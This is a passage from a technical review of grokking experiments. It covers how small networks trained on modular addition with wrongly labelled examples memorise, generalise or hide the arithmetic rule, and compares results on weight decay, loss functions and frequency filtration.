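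On other tasks, memorisation may even depend on the rule. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers with 5% wrong labels on four-digit addition and on questions such as "Who is the crush of Adam's mentor?" To work out the answer to such a question, the network must first identify the mentor. Reproducing a memorised wrong answer should not require this step. Yet when Du and colleagues erased information about the mentor from the network's internal activity, the network also became worse at reproducing the memorised wrong answers. The parts of the network that computed true answers appeared to be a subset of those that produced the memorised ones. Coexistence therefore does not always involve separate groups of neurons, even if that is a fair description of the two-layer networks that Doshi and colleagues studied.

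### Transformers, ReLU networks and a different loss

Doshi and colleagues repeated the mapping with a one-layer transformer, trained for 3,000 steps, and a three-layer ReLU network, trained for 5,000. As before, increasing the weight decay favoured generalisation over memorisation and made the neurons connected to the input more periodic. Both networks needed weight decay to reach full inversion. Dropout mostly produced confusion, and batch normalisation in the ReLU network produced only coexistence. Adding even 5% dropout to the three-layer network stopped it from memorising its training set over most of the map, and Doshi and colleagues say they do not fully understand why.

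A two-layer ReLU network needed more regularisation to grok than the original network with squared activations, and it never showed forgetting. Widening it tenfold, to 5,000 neurons, greatly improved its performance. The same change slightly harmed the original network, possibly because the extra neurons gave it more capacity to memorise.

Liu and Lu later studied width in more detail and found that, as they widened their networks, test accuracy fell near the width at which a network could just fit every label, then rose again. Narrower networks often gave the true answer on wrongly labelled examples because they lacked the capacity to memorise them. Widening a network can therefore take it from inversion to coexistence, with lower test accuracy in between. Stronger weight decay moved the dip to larger widths.

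Some networks can't reach coexistence at any width. If a network uses the same weights for both inputs, it must give the same output for 3 + 4 and 4 + 3. When random corruption gives those two training examples different labels, the network can match at most one. Liu and Lu confirmed that such networks failed to fit all the wrong labels, and that coexistence returned when they corrupted both orders of a pair in the same way.

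The loss function also had a large effect. Most classifiers, including those of Liu and Lu and of Wang and colleagues, use cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the labelled answer. When Doshi and colleagues replaced squared error with cross-entropy, the network tolerated corruption less well and needed much more regularisation. Inversion occurred only in a narrow band of weight decay values, and above that band the network was confused. With dropout, the network grokked only at very high rates.

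A likely reason is how much ignoring a wrong label adds to the loss. Suppose a network follows the rule exactly and outputs 1 for the true sum and 0 for everything else. Under squared error, each wrongly labelled example adds 2 to the loss (1 for the answer the network gave and 1 for the answer it didn't give). Under cross-entropy, the loss on that example depends on the probability the network gives the wrong label. It is 4.6 at a probability of 1% and 9.2 at 0.01%. As the network becomes more certain of the rule, its loss falls on correct labels but rises on every wrong label it hasn't memorised.

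Cross-entropy doesn't prevent coexistence, though. Wang and colleagues observed it with this loss, as did Liu and Lu. Doshi and colleagues made their comparison within one set-up, and other changes to the network can offset the effect of cross-entropy.

### Outcomes at a deadline

All six outcomes describe a network at the end of its run, but a single run can pass through several of them. Doshi and colleagues' regularised networks first reached high accuracy on both the training and the test set. They unlearned the wrong labels only later, when training accuracy dropped suddenly from 100% to about 65%. The same run could have counted as memorisation, coexistence or full inversion, depending on when the experimenter stopped it. The run with a weight decay of 20 would have counted as a success if it had ended earlier.

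The stages can also occur in a different order. In Du and colleagues' experiment on four-digit addition, the transformer generalised first. By about step 4,000, judging by the first digit of its answers, it gave the true sum on nearly all of the examples with wrong labels. After step 5,000 it began to memorise the wrong labels, and by the end it reproduced almost all of them while still generalising. This change from generalising without memorising to coexistence is the reverse of what happened in the regularised networks of Doshi and colleagues.

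Classifying networks by their final accuracy is still common. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) uses a cut-off of 95% and four categories: confusion, memorisation, grokking and comprehension. Comprehension means the network already answered at least half of the held-out questions correctly when it first fitted its training data. The scheme is for clean labels and has no category for full inversion, where test accuracy is high and training accuracy is low.

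In *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, Prakash and Martin (2026) trained a transformer on modular addition, and another network on handwritten digits, for far longer than usual. Both networks generalised, but their test accuracy later collapsed while their training accuracy stayed perfect. Even this late, final accuracy alone would misclassify the transformer as a memorising network, because it had generalised earlier in the run.

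The networks that Doshi and colleagues classified as memorising had until step 2,000 to generalise. Some had little prospect of doing so. At a training fraction of 0.1 and a corruption fraction of 0.9, for example, there are only about 100 correct labels among more than 800 wrong ones. But others had only slightly fewer training examples or slightly more corruption than networks that did generalise. As with the transformer that Tang and colleagues stopped at step 60,000, the classification shows that these networks had not generalised by the cutoff, but not that they would have kept memorising with more training.

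## Why would wrong labels delay or block the switch to the rule?

Wrong labels reduce what a network gains from learning the rule. The rule can't reproduce them, so a network that learns it must still memorise them or get them wrong. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) worked out the gain for clean labels, and their account can be extended to corrupted ones.

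"Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency" describes grokking as a competition between two circuits, or parts of the network's computation. The memorising circuit stores individual answers, while the rule circuit computes them. Both can fit a training set with clean labels perfectly, but they differ in efficiency. A circuit's efficiency is how high a score it can give the right answer for a given weight norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights).

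### A fixed cost and a growing one

Efficiency matters because cross-entropy loss and weight decay have opposite effects on the weights. A network that already answers every training question correctly can still lower its loss by scaling up its scores, which takes larger weights, but weight decay shrinks the weights. Training can therefore keep strengthening the more efficient circuit and weakening the other after training accuracy reaches 100%. If the rule circuit is more efficient, test accuracy eventually rises.

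A rule circuit that needs less weight norm than the memorising circuit produces a delay only if it also develops more slowly. Varma and colleagues checked this in a small simulation with two fixed lookup tables, one for each circuit, with adjustable strengths. The rule table needed half the weight norm of the memorising table but started with a much weaker learning signal. Memorisation came first, and the rule began to replace it at around step 2,500. When the rule table needed more weight norm than the memorising table, it never grew. When both tables learned equally fast, there was no delay.

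The losing circuit doesn't always disappear. Depending on how scores grow with the weights, the best solution provably either uses only the most efficient circuit or mixes the circuits. With the simulation's settings, the formula for the best solution gives a mixture in which the rule is eight times as strong as memorisation.

The size of the training set determines which circuit is more efficient. A rule circuit that handles 1,000 examples also handles the next one with nothing added, but a memorising circuit has to store it. The rule should therefore become more efficient than memorising once the training set is large enough. Varma and colleagues call the size at which this happens the critical dataset size. They predicted that this size wouldn't depend on the strength of weight decay, as long as there is some, because the strength doesn't change which circuit is more efficient.

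### Using random labels to isolate memorisation

To measure the weight norm of the memorising circuit and the rule circuit separately, Varma and colleagues needed networks that contained only one of them. For memorisation, they trained one-layer transformers with p = 113 on completely random labels. Random labels follow no rule, so the team attributed the whole weight norm to memorisation. For the rule, they trained on large sets of correct labels and checked that more than 95% of the network's output followed the cosine pattern of the Fourier solution.

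As predicted, the memorising networks needed a larger weight norm to reach a given score when they had more examples to store, while the norm of the rule networks didn't depend on the number of examples. Both norms varied a lot with the random starting point, and some memorising networks needed a smaller norm than some rule networks. The critical size therefore differs from run to run.

How much of the network the rule uses may also depend on the training method. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) found that every learning rule that led to grokking produced the same Fourier algorithm, but two changes to the training method spread it over 99% of a layer's neurons instead of 60%, with similar accuracy.

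### Taking examples away

The account also predicts that if a network has generalised and its training set then shrinks below the critical size, further training will undo the generalisation, because memorising is again more efficient. Varma and colleagues call this ungrokking.

In one experiment, networks trained on the full table of 12,769 pairs then continued training on random subsets of between 390 and 1,494 pairs. On the smallest subsets, test accuracy fell from 100% to nearly zero while training accuracy stayed perfect. The change was sharp and came at almost the same subset size for every strength of weight decay tested. Forgetting usually involves training on something new, but these networks saw only examples from their original training set.

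Near the critical dataset size, the memorising and generalising circuits should be about equally efficient, and a mixture of the two could give middling test accuracy. To look for this, researchers trained 200 networks from scratch on 1,500 to 2,050 examples. At least six clearly generalised only partially by the end of training. Others stayed at an intermediate accuracy for millions of epochs before generalising fully. A similar balance might explain why Swaroop's networks averaged 55% test accuracy at 10% corruption, although networks still partway through a slow transition would look the same.

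The critical size also depends on where training starts. Networks that had already generalised still scored about 70% on the test with 800 to 1,000 examples, or 6% to 8% of the table. A network trained from scratch needed about 2,000 examples to reach the same score. Varma and colleagues themselves call the concept oversimplified for this reason.

### Later tests of the threshold

Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025), in *When Data Falls Short*, got a transformer to generalise from less data than the supposed minimum. They first trained one transformer on addition modulo 113 until it generalised. They then trained a second on addition modulo 107, using the first network's output probabilities as well as the usual labels. With 20% of the addition table, the second network generalised quickly, even without weight decay and while its weight norm was rising. Without the first network's output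 probabilities, it had not generalised after 30,000 iterations.

This shows that the number of examples isn't decisive on its own, but it is weaker evidence against the efficiency argument, because a full set of probabilities carries more information than a single label. The threshold of about 25% that Singh and colleagues report is also hard to separate from their training budget. Some of Varma and colleagues' networks generalised with 12% to 16% of the table after millions of epochs, and Tang and colleagues' transformers trained on clean labels needed only 20%.

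The training budget also complicates the prediction about weight decay. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026), very small networks learned addition modulo 10 from 80% of the table. The share that generalised rose from 20% without weight decay to 90% at a decay of 0.1, then dropped to zero at 1.0. These results are compatible with the prediction by Varma and colleagues, which concerns networks that have finished changing. Weight decay can affect whether a network generalises within the budget without changing the critical size, and too much can stop it learning anything.

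This account does not explain the late collapse that Prakash and Martin observed. The collapse happened on an unchanged dataset with no weight decay, so neither a shrinking training set nor pressure toward small weights can have caused it.

### Adding wrong labels to the sum

The same comparison can be made for corrupted labels, as in the following illustration, which Varma and colleagues did not test. Let G be the sum of the squared weights in the rule circuit, and M(n) the sum of the squared weights needed to memorise n examples. This measure is a natural choice because the two sums can be added when a network contains both circuits. It is also the quantity that weight decay penalises in their account.

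With D training examples and clean labels, the rule is cheaper when M(D) is greater than G. If a fraction ξ of the labels is wrong, a network that uses the rule must also memorise ξD exceptions, at a total cost of G + M(ξD). Memorising everything still costs M(D). The rule plus exceptions is therefore cheaper only when

M(D) − M(ξD) > G.

How much this raises the critical size depends on the shape of M. If every memorised example adds the same amount to M, the critical size grows by a factor of 1/(1 − ξ), so the network needs the same number of correct labels as before. If M grows as the square root of n, the first examples add the most. M for a fifth of the training set is then 45% of M for the whole set, so the rule saves much less, and the factor becomes 1/(1 − √ξ)². If M instead grows as the square of n, because stored examples increasingly interfere with one another, the factor is only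 1/√(1 − ξ²).

| Corruption fraction | M grows as n² | M grows as n | M grows as √n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.00 | 1.05 | 1.66 |
| 10% | 1.01 | 1.11 | 2.14 |
| 20% | 1.02 | 1.25 | 3.27 |
| 50% | 1.15 | 2.00 | 11.66 |

Suppose that the critical size for clean labels is 10% of the table, and that a network trains on 30% of it, as Tang and colleagues' transformer did. With a straight line, the critical size rises to 11% of the table at ξ = 0.1 and 12.5% at ξ = 0.2. The rule is still much more efficient than memorising, so if the network failed to generalise at 20% corruption, slow training would have to be the reason. With a square root, the critical size rises to 21% of the table at ξ = 0.1 and 33% at ξ = 0.2. The network should then generalise at 10% corruption but not at 20%, however long it trains.

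The square root reproduces what Tang and colleagues saw, but this is poor evidence for it, because any clean threshold between about 9% and 14% of the table would match equally well. Nobody has measured the threshold for their transformer. The same 20% of wrong labels could have almost no effect or block the switch to the rule, depending on a curve that has to be measured.

### What shape is the curve?

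Several results bear on the shape of M, but most concern the number of parameters (the individual weights) and ignore their size. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, trained small transformers on random labels and found that storage capacity was roughly proportional to the number of parameters, at about 0.785 bits per parameter. *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets* (2024) treats noisy yes-or-no labels as a rule combined with a list of flipped answers. It proves that a network can store the flips using a number of parameters roughly proportional to the number of flips. Both results suggest that M is a straight line.

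By contrast, *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) proves that roughly √N parameters are enough to memorise N examples. The network in the proof is only 12 neurons wide and gets deeper as N grows, so it is very unlike a one- or two-layer transformer. The proof also shows only that such a network exists, and training might never find it.

*Fundamental tradeoffs between memorization and robustness* (Dohmatob, 2021) also reports a square root, for simplified two-layer networks. In some of these networks, memorising n examples requires the output to change more sharply with the input, and this sharpness grows at least as fast as √n. The sharpness is measured as the square root of an average of squares. Its square, which is more comparable to a sum of squared weights, therefore grows at least in proportion to n. So a norm that grows as √n can correspond to an M that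 grows linearly with n.

The random-label runs of Varma and colleagues come closest to measuring the right quantity. In those runs, the weight norm rose with the number of memorised examples, but Varma and colleagues did not fit a formula to the rise. An experimenter could repeat the runs with the network used in a corruption experiment and measure M(D) and M(ξD) directly.

### Overriding the rule or ignoring the label

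The sum assumes that an exception is equally hard to store whether or not the network also contains the rule. It is probably harder with the rule present, because the memorised answer then has to score higher than the rule's answer. For example, suppose p = 113 and the network must give a wrong label a probability of 99%. The label needs a score of 9.3 if all the other candidates score 0, but 14.6 if the rule circuit gives the true sum a score of 10 and the rest still score 0.

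If overriding the rule doubled the resources needed to store each exception, the straight-line factor at 20% corruption would rise from 1.25 to 1.67. At 50% corruption, storing the exceptions would take as many resources as memorising the whole training set, so using the rule as well would always take more than memorising alone, however large the training set was.

The network can also leave the wrong labels unfitted, at a higher loss, which leads to inversion. It then needs only the rule circuit, so wrong labels might do less damage than the sum suggests. Stronger weight decay favours this option because it increases the penalty for storing an exception relative to the loss from getting it wrong. With wrong labels, the critical size should therefore depend on the strength of decay. Varma and colleagues' argument that the strength doesn't matter relies on both circuits fitting the training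 labels equally well, and the rule circuit doesn't fit the wrong ones.

*The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) studied this trade-off in a model simple enough to solve exactly. Some of its labels follow a rule and the rest are random "facts". The learners are kernel methods, which compare each new input with the training examples. With almost no regularisation, all the nonlinear kernels considered could fit every label. More regularisation could improve performance on the rule but worsen recall of the facts. For some kernels, one setting was best for both, so the trade-off isn't inevitable.

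*Spectral Weight Decay* (2026) tests a form of weight decay that favours weight matrices with fewer independent directions. On handwritten digits with 60% label noise, networks trained with it memorised fewer wrong labels than networks trained with ordinary weight decay, and their accuracy was up to 17.78 percentage points higher. This wasn't a grokking experiment, but the result suggests that the kind of regularisation matters as well as its strength.

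### Does training find the cheaper solution?

The main objection to the account is that one solution can be more efficient than another without training finding it quickly, or at all. In Varma and colleagues' own experiments on small training sets, networks that had previously generalised always ended with a lower training loss than networks trained from scratch, so a better solution existed that training from a random start had not reached. Nanda and colleagues also found signs that, without weight decay, their transformer didn't form the rule circuit at all, in which case the memorising circuit had nothing to compete with.

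Which solution develops first can also matter more than the capacity to store them. Song and Ye timed how long transformers of different sizes took to learn modular division and to memorise an equally large set of random labels. Smaller transformers often generalised with no delay, even though they had enough capacity to memorise the training set, because they learned the rule faster. The size at which the two times were equal roughly predicted where consistent grokking began, although the actual size was typically about 32% smaller.

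One reply to the objection is that weight decay determines how fast the switch happens. *The Geometry of Grokking* (Musat, 2025) describes a minimal model with two weights that learns to add from a single example, 1 + 1 = 2. The model's output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, so any two weights that sum to 2 fit the example, but only (1, 1) adds other numbers correctly. Starting from (−1, 1), training quickly reaches about (0, 2), which fits the example but not the rule. Weight decay then slowly moves the weights along the line of perfect fits until they are close to (1, 1), where the squared weights add up to 2 instead of 4. This takes longer when the decay is weaker.

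*A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir, 2025) proves that the same two phases occur much more generally when weight decay is very weak. The network first fits the data. After a time proportional to 1/λ, where λ is the strength of weight decay, its weights begin to shrink while it maintains the fit. If the network fitted the wrong labels too in the first phase, it should keep fitting them in the second, which would lead to coexistence. The result does not cover the strong weight decay under which Doshi and colleagues saw wrong labels being unlearned.

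The proof allows the drift to stop before it reaches the rule, at a local minimum where every small change that preserves the fit would increase the weights, even if another solution has much smaller weights. Wrong labels could then block generalisation by keeping the network at such a minimum, although nobody has shown that this happens in modular addition. The proof also applies only to regression, where the network predicts numerical values, and the extension to classifiers trained with cross-entropy is still open.

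*The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (Truong, Truong and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for this drift. The delay is inversely proportional to the rate at which the weights shrink, and proportional to the logarithm of the ratio between the squared weight norms before and after generalisation. The paper tests the formula on 293 runs with clean labels. To apply it to corrupted labels, suppose that memorising everything takes a squared norm of 10 and the rule takes 1. With clean labels the logarithm is 2.3. If a fifth of the labels are wrong and each exception adds as much to the squared norm as any other memorised example, the final squared norm rises to 3 and the logarithm falls to 1.2. Wrong labels should then roughly halve the delay, which is hard to reconcile with the failure of Tang and colleagues' transformer at 20%. The time needed to shrink the weights therefore can't be the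 whole explanation. Wrong labels may also slow the growth of the rule circuit, which the formula doesn't describe.

Researchers also disagree about whether grokking depends on small weights. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) describes networks whose weight norm rose as they generalised, including one trained on modular addition without weight decay. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) attributes grokking to the effective learning rate, the size of each adjustment relative to the weights, which weight decay increases by shrinking the weights. According to *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025), weight decay mainly prevents rounding errors and stops the network from endlessly scaling up its scores. Varma and colleagues accept that their account is incomplete because grokking can occur without weight decay. They suggest that gradient descent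 by itself also tends towards efficient circuits, and that the two effects add up. *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (2025) found grokking with penalties other than ordinary weight decay, so the relevant penalty may not always be the sum of squared weights.

Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, tested the role of the norm by holding it fixed throughout training. They recorded the norm at which a two-layer network normally generalised, then rescaled the weights after every step to keep the norm at a chosen multiple of that value. The network generalised at every norm in the main range they tested, from 15% below the usual value to 15% above it, but each additional 10% roughly doubled the time it took. A high norm could therefore seem to prevent generalisation entirely in a run with a fixed budget. This is compatible with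 a competition between circuits, since training can still shift weight from one circuit to the other while the total norm stays the same. The effect changed when they added layer normalisation to a transformer, and all of their experiments used clean labels.

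## Can a network that fails the test still contain the rule?

A network answers with whichever candidate scores highest, so its test accuracy can be near zero even if some of its weights compute the right sum. The weights that store wrong labels also affect the scores on unseen pairs. A neuron that helps to give 3 + 4 the label 9 will usually react to 3 + 5 as well, because both sums include 3, and many such reactions together can push a wrong answer's score above the right one's. To find out whether this has happened, an experimenter has to remove the memorised content and test what is left.

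Liu and Lu did this with two-layer ReLU networks of 17 to 4,097 hidden neurons on addition modulo 113. They trained on half of the table, kept 20% for validation and 30% for testing, and ran 200,000 full-batch epochs. By default, they used AdamW with a learning rate of 0.001, a weight decay of 0.1 and one random seed.

### Keeping one wave per neuron

In Gromov's exact solution for squared activations, a neuron's three lists of weights (for a, for b and for the answer) are waves of the same frequency. Liu and Lu's method, frequency filtration, forces every neuron into this form:

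1. Split the neuron's output weights into waves with a Fourier transform.
2. Find the frequency of the strongest wave.
3. Keep only that frequency in all three lists and discard everything else.
4. Repeat for every neuron, then test the filtered network without further training.

For p = 5, filtering one list could look like this:

| Number | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained weights | 1.50 | −0.10 | −0.65 | −0.65 | −0.10 |
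| Kept (frequency 1) | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| Discarded (frequency 2) | 0.50 | −0.40 | 0.15 | 0.15 | −0.40 |

Liu and Lu also built a second network from the discarded parts. It still reproduced many of the wrong labels but contributed little to test accuracy. The filtered network reproduced few of the wrong labels. It could reach near-perfect test accuracy even after training with 80% of the labels wrong, although the unfiltered network did badly.

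In that experiment, the network saw correct labels for only about 10% of the table. The full table has 12,769 pairs, and half of them gives about 6,384 training examples. At 80% corruption, about 5,107 of these have wrong labels and 1,277 have correct ones. Varma and colleagues' transformers needed at least 12% of the table even with clean labels and millions of epochs, though they were a different kind of network.

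Wang and colleagues suggest why the rule could form under these conditions. They analysed the start of training, when the weights are still small, and found that randomly redrawing labels multiplies the average push towards the Fourier solution by 1 − ξ without changing its direction. At 80% corruption, the push is a fifth as strong as with clean labels. The wrong labels also add random errors with no preferred direction.

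Liu and Lu tried a similar filter on a transformer, keeping only the 20 strongest frequencies in the final layer of weights, which turns the network's internal activity into scores:

| | Correct training labels | Wrong training labels | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 100% | 100% | 76.8% |
| After filtering | 98.1% | 36.8% | 87.8% |

This is a single before-and-after comparison, and the transformer answered most unseen pairs correctly even before filtering. It shows that filtering can remove much of the memorised content from a transformer, but it provides little evidence about transformers that fail the test completely.

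Selecting whole neurons recovered much less of the rule, even when Liu and Lu also filtered the neurons they kept. It did worse even though they used the correct answers in the validation set to decide how many neurons to keep, while the filter never needs those answers. On multiplication, where periodicity helped little, they had more success ranking neurons by "strength", their estimate of the most a neuron could add to any answer's score.

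### Does the filter reveal the rule or supply it?

Liu and Lu designed the filter around the known solution to modular addition, so a sceptic could say that it adds the rule to a network that lacked it. The filter does supply two parts of the solution, since it makes each neuron use a single frequency and makes that frequency the same in all three lists.

It doesn't supply the phases, which say where each wave starts. With squared activations, a neuron whose waves have phases φₐ, φ_b and φ_c adds a term to candidate c's score proportional to

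cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p + φₐ + φ_b − φ_c).

If φₐ + φ_b = φ_c, this term is largest at the correct answer. If the phases are unrelated, the term is largest at different answers for different neurons, and their contributions mostly cancel. The filter does not change the phases learned in training. Liu and Lu found that these phases approximately satisfied the equation, though less closely as corruption increased.

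The filtered network can do well even if the phases match only loosely. If the mismatch φₐ + φ_b − φ_c varies evenly between −120° and 120° across the neurons, the average contribution to the correct answer is still 41% of what perfect matching would give. This shared contribution grows in proportion to the number of neurons, while the random part grows only as the square root of that number, so a wide network can still score highly. High accuracy after filtering is therefore evidence that many neurons carry a consistent trace of the rule, though that trace may fall well short of a finished circuit. A trace spread across many neurons would also explain why discarding whole neurons works less well than filtering them all.

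The filter is unlikely to create the rule, because it also works on networks trained on subtraction, where the phases approximately satisfy φₐ − φ_b = φ_c. Nothing in the filter distinguishes addition from subtraction, so the information about which operation to perform must come from the trained weights.

In the other result, Liu and Lu replaced ReLU after training with its mirror image, which outputs zero for positive inputs and the absolute value of negative ones. Test accuracy stayed the same or improved, while accuracy on the wrong labels fell. ReLU can be written as (|x| + x)/2 and its mirror image as (|x| − x)/2, so the swap keeps the |x| term and reverses the sign of the x term. The rule seems to rely mainly on the |x| term, and the memorised labels more on the x term. An experimenter could make this swap without knowing anything about frequencies or the Fourier solution.

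Still, some of the filtered network's accuracy probably comes from the filter itself. Filtering also raised test accuracy in networks trained on clean labels, and it took networks with squared activations above a limit that extra width had not overcome. It may have been removing leftover memorisation in those networks too, but it could equally have been correcting an imprecise version of the rule. The two halves of a filtered network also don't add up to the original, because ReLU acts on the sum of a neuron's inputs, so the accuracy of the filtered half doesn't measure how much of the original network was computing the rule.

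### Controls with no rule to find

The most direct control would be to train the same networks on completely random labels, filter them and test them on addition. These networks never had a rule to learn, so their accuracy should stay near 1 in 113. If it rose well above that, the filter would be supplying the answer itself. Filtering untrained networks would check whether the filter can do this with random weights alone. Liu and Lu report neither control.

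Swaroop took networks whose test accuracy had fallen to 0.4% at 30% corruption, measured the frequency and phases of every neuron, and rebuilt the networks from ideal waves, using square waves for the inputs and cosines for the output. The rebuilt networks averaged 95.8% on unseen pairs, compared with 98.5% for a network of the same width and design built without training and with perfectly matched phases. Swaroop also applied the rebuilding procedure to random weights and concluded that the procedure doesn't produce the high accuracy by itself.

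Swaroop's result makes the hidden rule considerably more believable, especially because it is averaged over 15 random seeds. But the rebuilding changes more than Liu and Lu's filter does. It gives every wave the same height, so a neuron with a faint wave counts as much as one with a strong wave. The result shows that the trained weights contained enough information to reconstruct the rule, but not that an intact rule circuit was running underneath the memorised answers. Swaroop's corrupted networks also had at most 30% wrong labels, so the experiment doesn't include a network trained on random labels alone.

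Research on images shows why such controls matter. Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025), in *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, trained image networks on partly random labels, then used a probe (a simple classifier) to classify test images from the activity in the networks' hidden layers. The probe finds the directions in which each label's training examples vary most and assigns a new image to the label whose directions fit best. When 80% of the labels on handwritten digits were redrawn at random, the network scored about 32% on the test, while the probe scored over 80% using the same corrupted labels.

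The controls complicate this result. When Ketha and Ramaswamy redrew every label, the network's own accuracy was at chance, yet a probe built with the true labels still reached 95%. The experimenters supplied those true labels, so the probe's score can't show that the network had learned to recognise digits from its training labels. Probes on untrained networks also scored well above chance, and at high corruption they sometimes beat probes on trained networks. Pictures of the same digit already resemble one another, and even random weights preserve some of that resemblance. Modular addition avoids this particular problem because its inputs are arbitrary symbols.

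A later paper by the same two researchers, *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization* (2026), tests whether a network itself could use the hidden information. They computed one direction per label from the last hidden layer, using only the corrupted training data, and replaced the output layer's weights with these directions. Test accuracy improved without further training in many of their networks, although a larger network, ResNet-18, often got worse. This is a stricter test than a separate probe because the edited network has to produce the answers through its own layers.

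The method's flexibility also matters. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm if the mapping between them can be arbitrarily complicated. Frequency filtration is far more restricted. It makes one choice per neuron, based on that neuron's own weights, and adjusts nothing to improve the match with the correct sums. That makes a false positive much less likely, but it doesn't make up for the missing random-label control.

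### Wrong labels first, the rule later

If networks learned the rule before they memorised the wrong labels, an experimenter could stop training early. Stopping early often works in image recognition, but Liu and Lu's networks fitted the wrong labels slightly before they learned the rule. This happened with several training algorithms, and the gap was largest when few labels were wrong.

Liu and Lu's explanation concerns the gradient, the direction in which a training step changes the weights. In full-batch training, this direction combines the corrections for all the examples. They measured how much the first steps reduced the loss per example for correctly and wrongly labelled examples. The corrections for the two groups partly conflicted, but the combined step reduced the loss for both, and by more for the wrongly labelled examples. They attribute this difference to the smaller number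 of wrong labels.

The size of the group can't be the whole explanation. Each group loses the same total amount of progress to the conflict, so the smaller group loses more per example. The wrong labels must therefore gain more from one another's corrections, or the correct labels must gain less. Wang and colleagues, whose team includes Liu and Lu, found a reason in the addition table. Each answer occurs only once in any row, so two correct labels in the same row are never equal. But a wrong label can equal another label in its row, so a correction that makes that answer more likely for the row helps both examples.

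Counting matching labels gives an estimate of the effect's size. With p = 113 and half the table used for training, each row has about 56 training examples. At 20% corruption, a wrong label matches about 0.5 other labels in its row on average. A correct label matches about 0.1, because only the 11 or so wrong labels in the row can match it, so the ratio is five to one. At 5% corruption the ratio is about twenty to one, which fits Liu and Lu's finding that the head start is larger when fewer labels are wrong.

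Liu and Lu suggest that the effect also occurs with handwritten digits, but their figures don't support this. With 5% wrong labels, the network matched 10.87% of the wrong labels and 2.86% of the correct ones after the first epoch. A network that gives the true digit 2.86% of the time gives one of the nine other digits 97.14% of the time, so if the wrong labels are spread evenly over those nine digits, it will match about 10.8% of them by accident. The network therefore need not have memorised any wrong labels. Accidental matches are too rare to explain the result in modular addition, where there are 112 wrong answers.

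The rule then develops later, but still before test accuracy rises. Nanda and colleagues tracked it with restricted loss, which is the loss when only the rule's main frequencies contribute to the network's output. In Mehendale and Chopra's clean-label runs that generalised, restricted loss was halfway through its fall about 2,000 steps before test accuracy reached 95%. Swaroop's rebuilt networks suggest the same under label noise. Those rebuilt with weights from the moment the original network first fitted 99% of its training labels already had substantial accuracy, while the original's test accuracy was near zero.

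### True answers underneath memorised ones

Du and colleagues examined how their transformers stored wrong labels after learning four-digit addition. Of the 40,000 training examples, 2,000 had wrong answers, and every digit of a wrong answer differed from the true one, so the network couldn't produce any of those digits by adding. These networks generalised before they memorised, and the smaller training batches may be one reason. Liu and Lu expect the head start of wrong labels to weaken when each batch contains different wrong labels. However, the task was also very different.

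To see how the network arrived at a memorised answer, Du and colleagues used the logit lens, which applies the network's final readout to an earlier layer. They looked at the first digit of the answer on wrongly labelled training examples. At layer 2, the readout gave the true digit about 50% of the time and the memorised one about 10%. At layer 3, it almost always gave the memorised digit. The network evidently still computed the true answer and then overrode it.

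This is more convincing because it comes from the logit lens, which involves no training. A probe trained on the first digit could reach about 50% just by learning which leading digits go together. Du and colleagues did use trained probes for their questions about chains of relationships, where that shortcut wasn't available, and a probe recovered the true answer on more than 30% of wrongly labelled examples, compared with 5% for guessing.

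Du and colleagues also found how some of the overriding works in the addition network. One training example gave 3536 + 4028 as 6108 instead of 7564. The neuron that mattered most for this mistake normally responded strongly to sums between 7,000 and 9,000. After memorisation it still responded strongly to most of them, but its response to this example had dropped from 2.07 to 0.18. They call these small exceptions outlier heuristics. When they replaced the activity of the later neurons with activity recorded before memorisation, the network largely stopped giving its wrong answers, and its accuracy on unseen sums returned to 100%.

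The memorised answers didn't depend on any single part of the input. Attention heads move information between positions in the text. Switching off the heads that carried the leading digits damaged true answers badly and memorised ones less, while switching off the heads that carried the second digits harmed memorised answers more than true ones. Du and colleagues conclude that the network spreads each exception over several digits and intermediate results rather than looking it up from one exact combination. Liu and Lu similarly found that memorisation and the rule are hard to separate neuron by neuron.

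Du and colleagues used only 2% to 10% wrong labels, and their main networks passed the test on unseen questions. Their experiments therefore show that a network can compute the true answer and give a different one, but they don't show that this is why networks fail the test. The evidence for that explanation comes from the filtered and rebuilt networks.

Poor test accuracy alone therefore doesn't show that a network never learned the rule. The transformer that Tang and colleagues trained with 20% shuffled labels may have contained a partial or even nearly complete version of the rule, and the lack of a prominent loop in its embeddings doesn't exclude this. Filtering its final weights would test this more directly and require no further training, provided that the experimenter also filtered a transformer trained on random labels for comparison.

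## Why do some networks tolerate far more corruption than others?

Tang and colleagues' transformer did not generalise within its training budget at 20% corruption. Doshi and colleagues' two-layer network generalised at 35%, and Liu and Lu recovered the rule from networks trained at 80%. These percentages aren't directly comparable, because the three teams used different networks, training settings and amounts of data. In the table below, an asterisk marks a figure calculated from the published settings. Cumulative decay is the learning rate times the weight decay times the number of steps.

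| | Tang and colleagues | Doshi and colleagues, MLP | Doshi and colleagues, transformer | Liu and Lu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Two-layer transformer | Two-layer MLP, squared activation | One-layer transformer | Two-layer MLP, ReLU |
| Modulus | 113, 149 or 197 | 97 | 97 | 113 |
| Training fraction | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Highest corruption survived | 10% | At least 35% | 20% in the examples analysed | 80%, after filtering only |
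| Correctly labelled share of the table* | 27% | 33% | 64% | 10% |
| Loss | Not stated | Squared error | Squared error | Cross-entropy |
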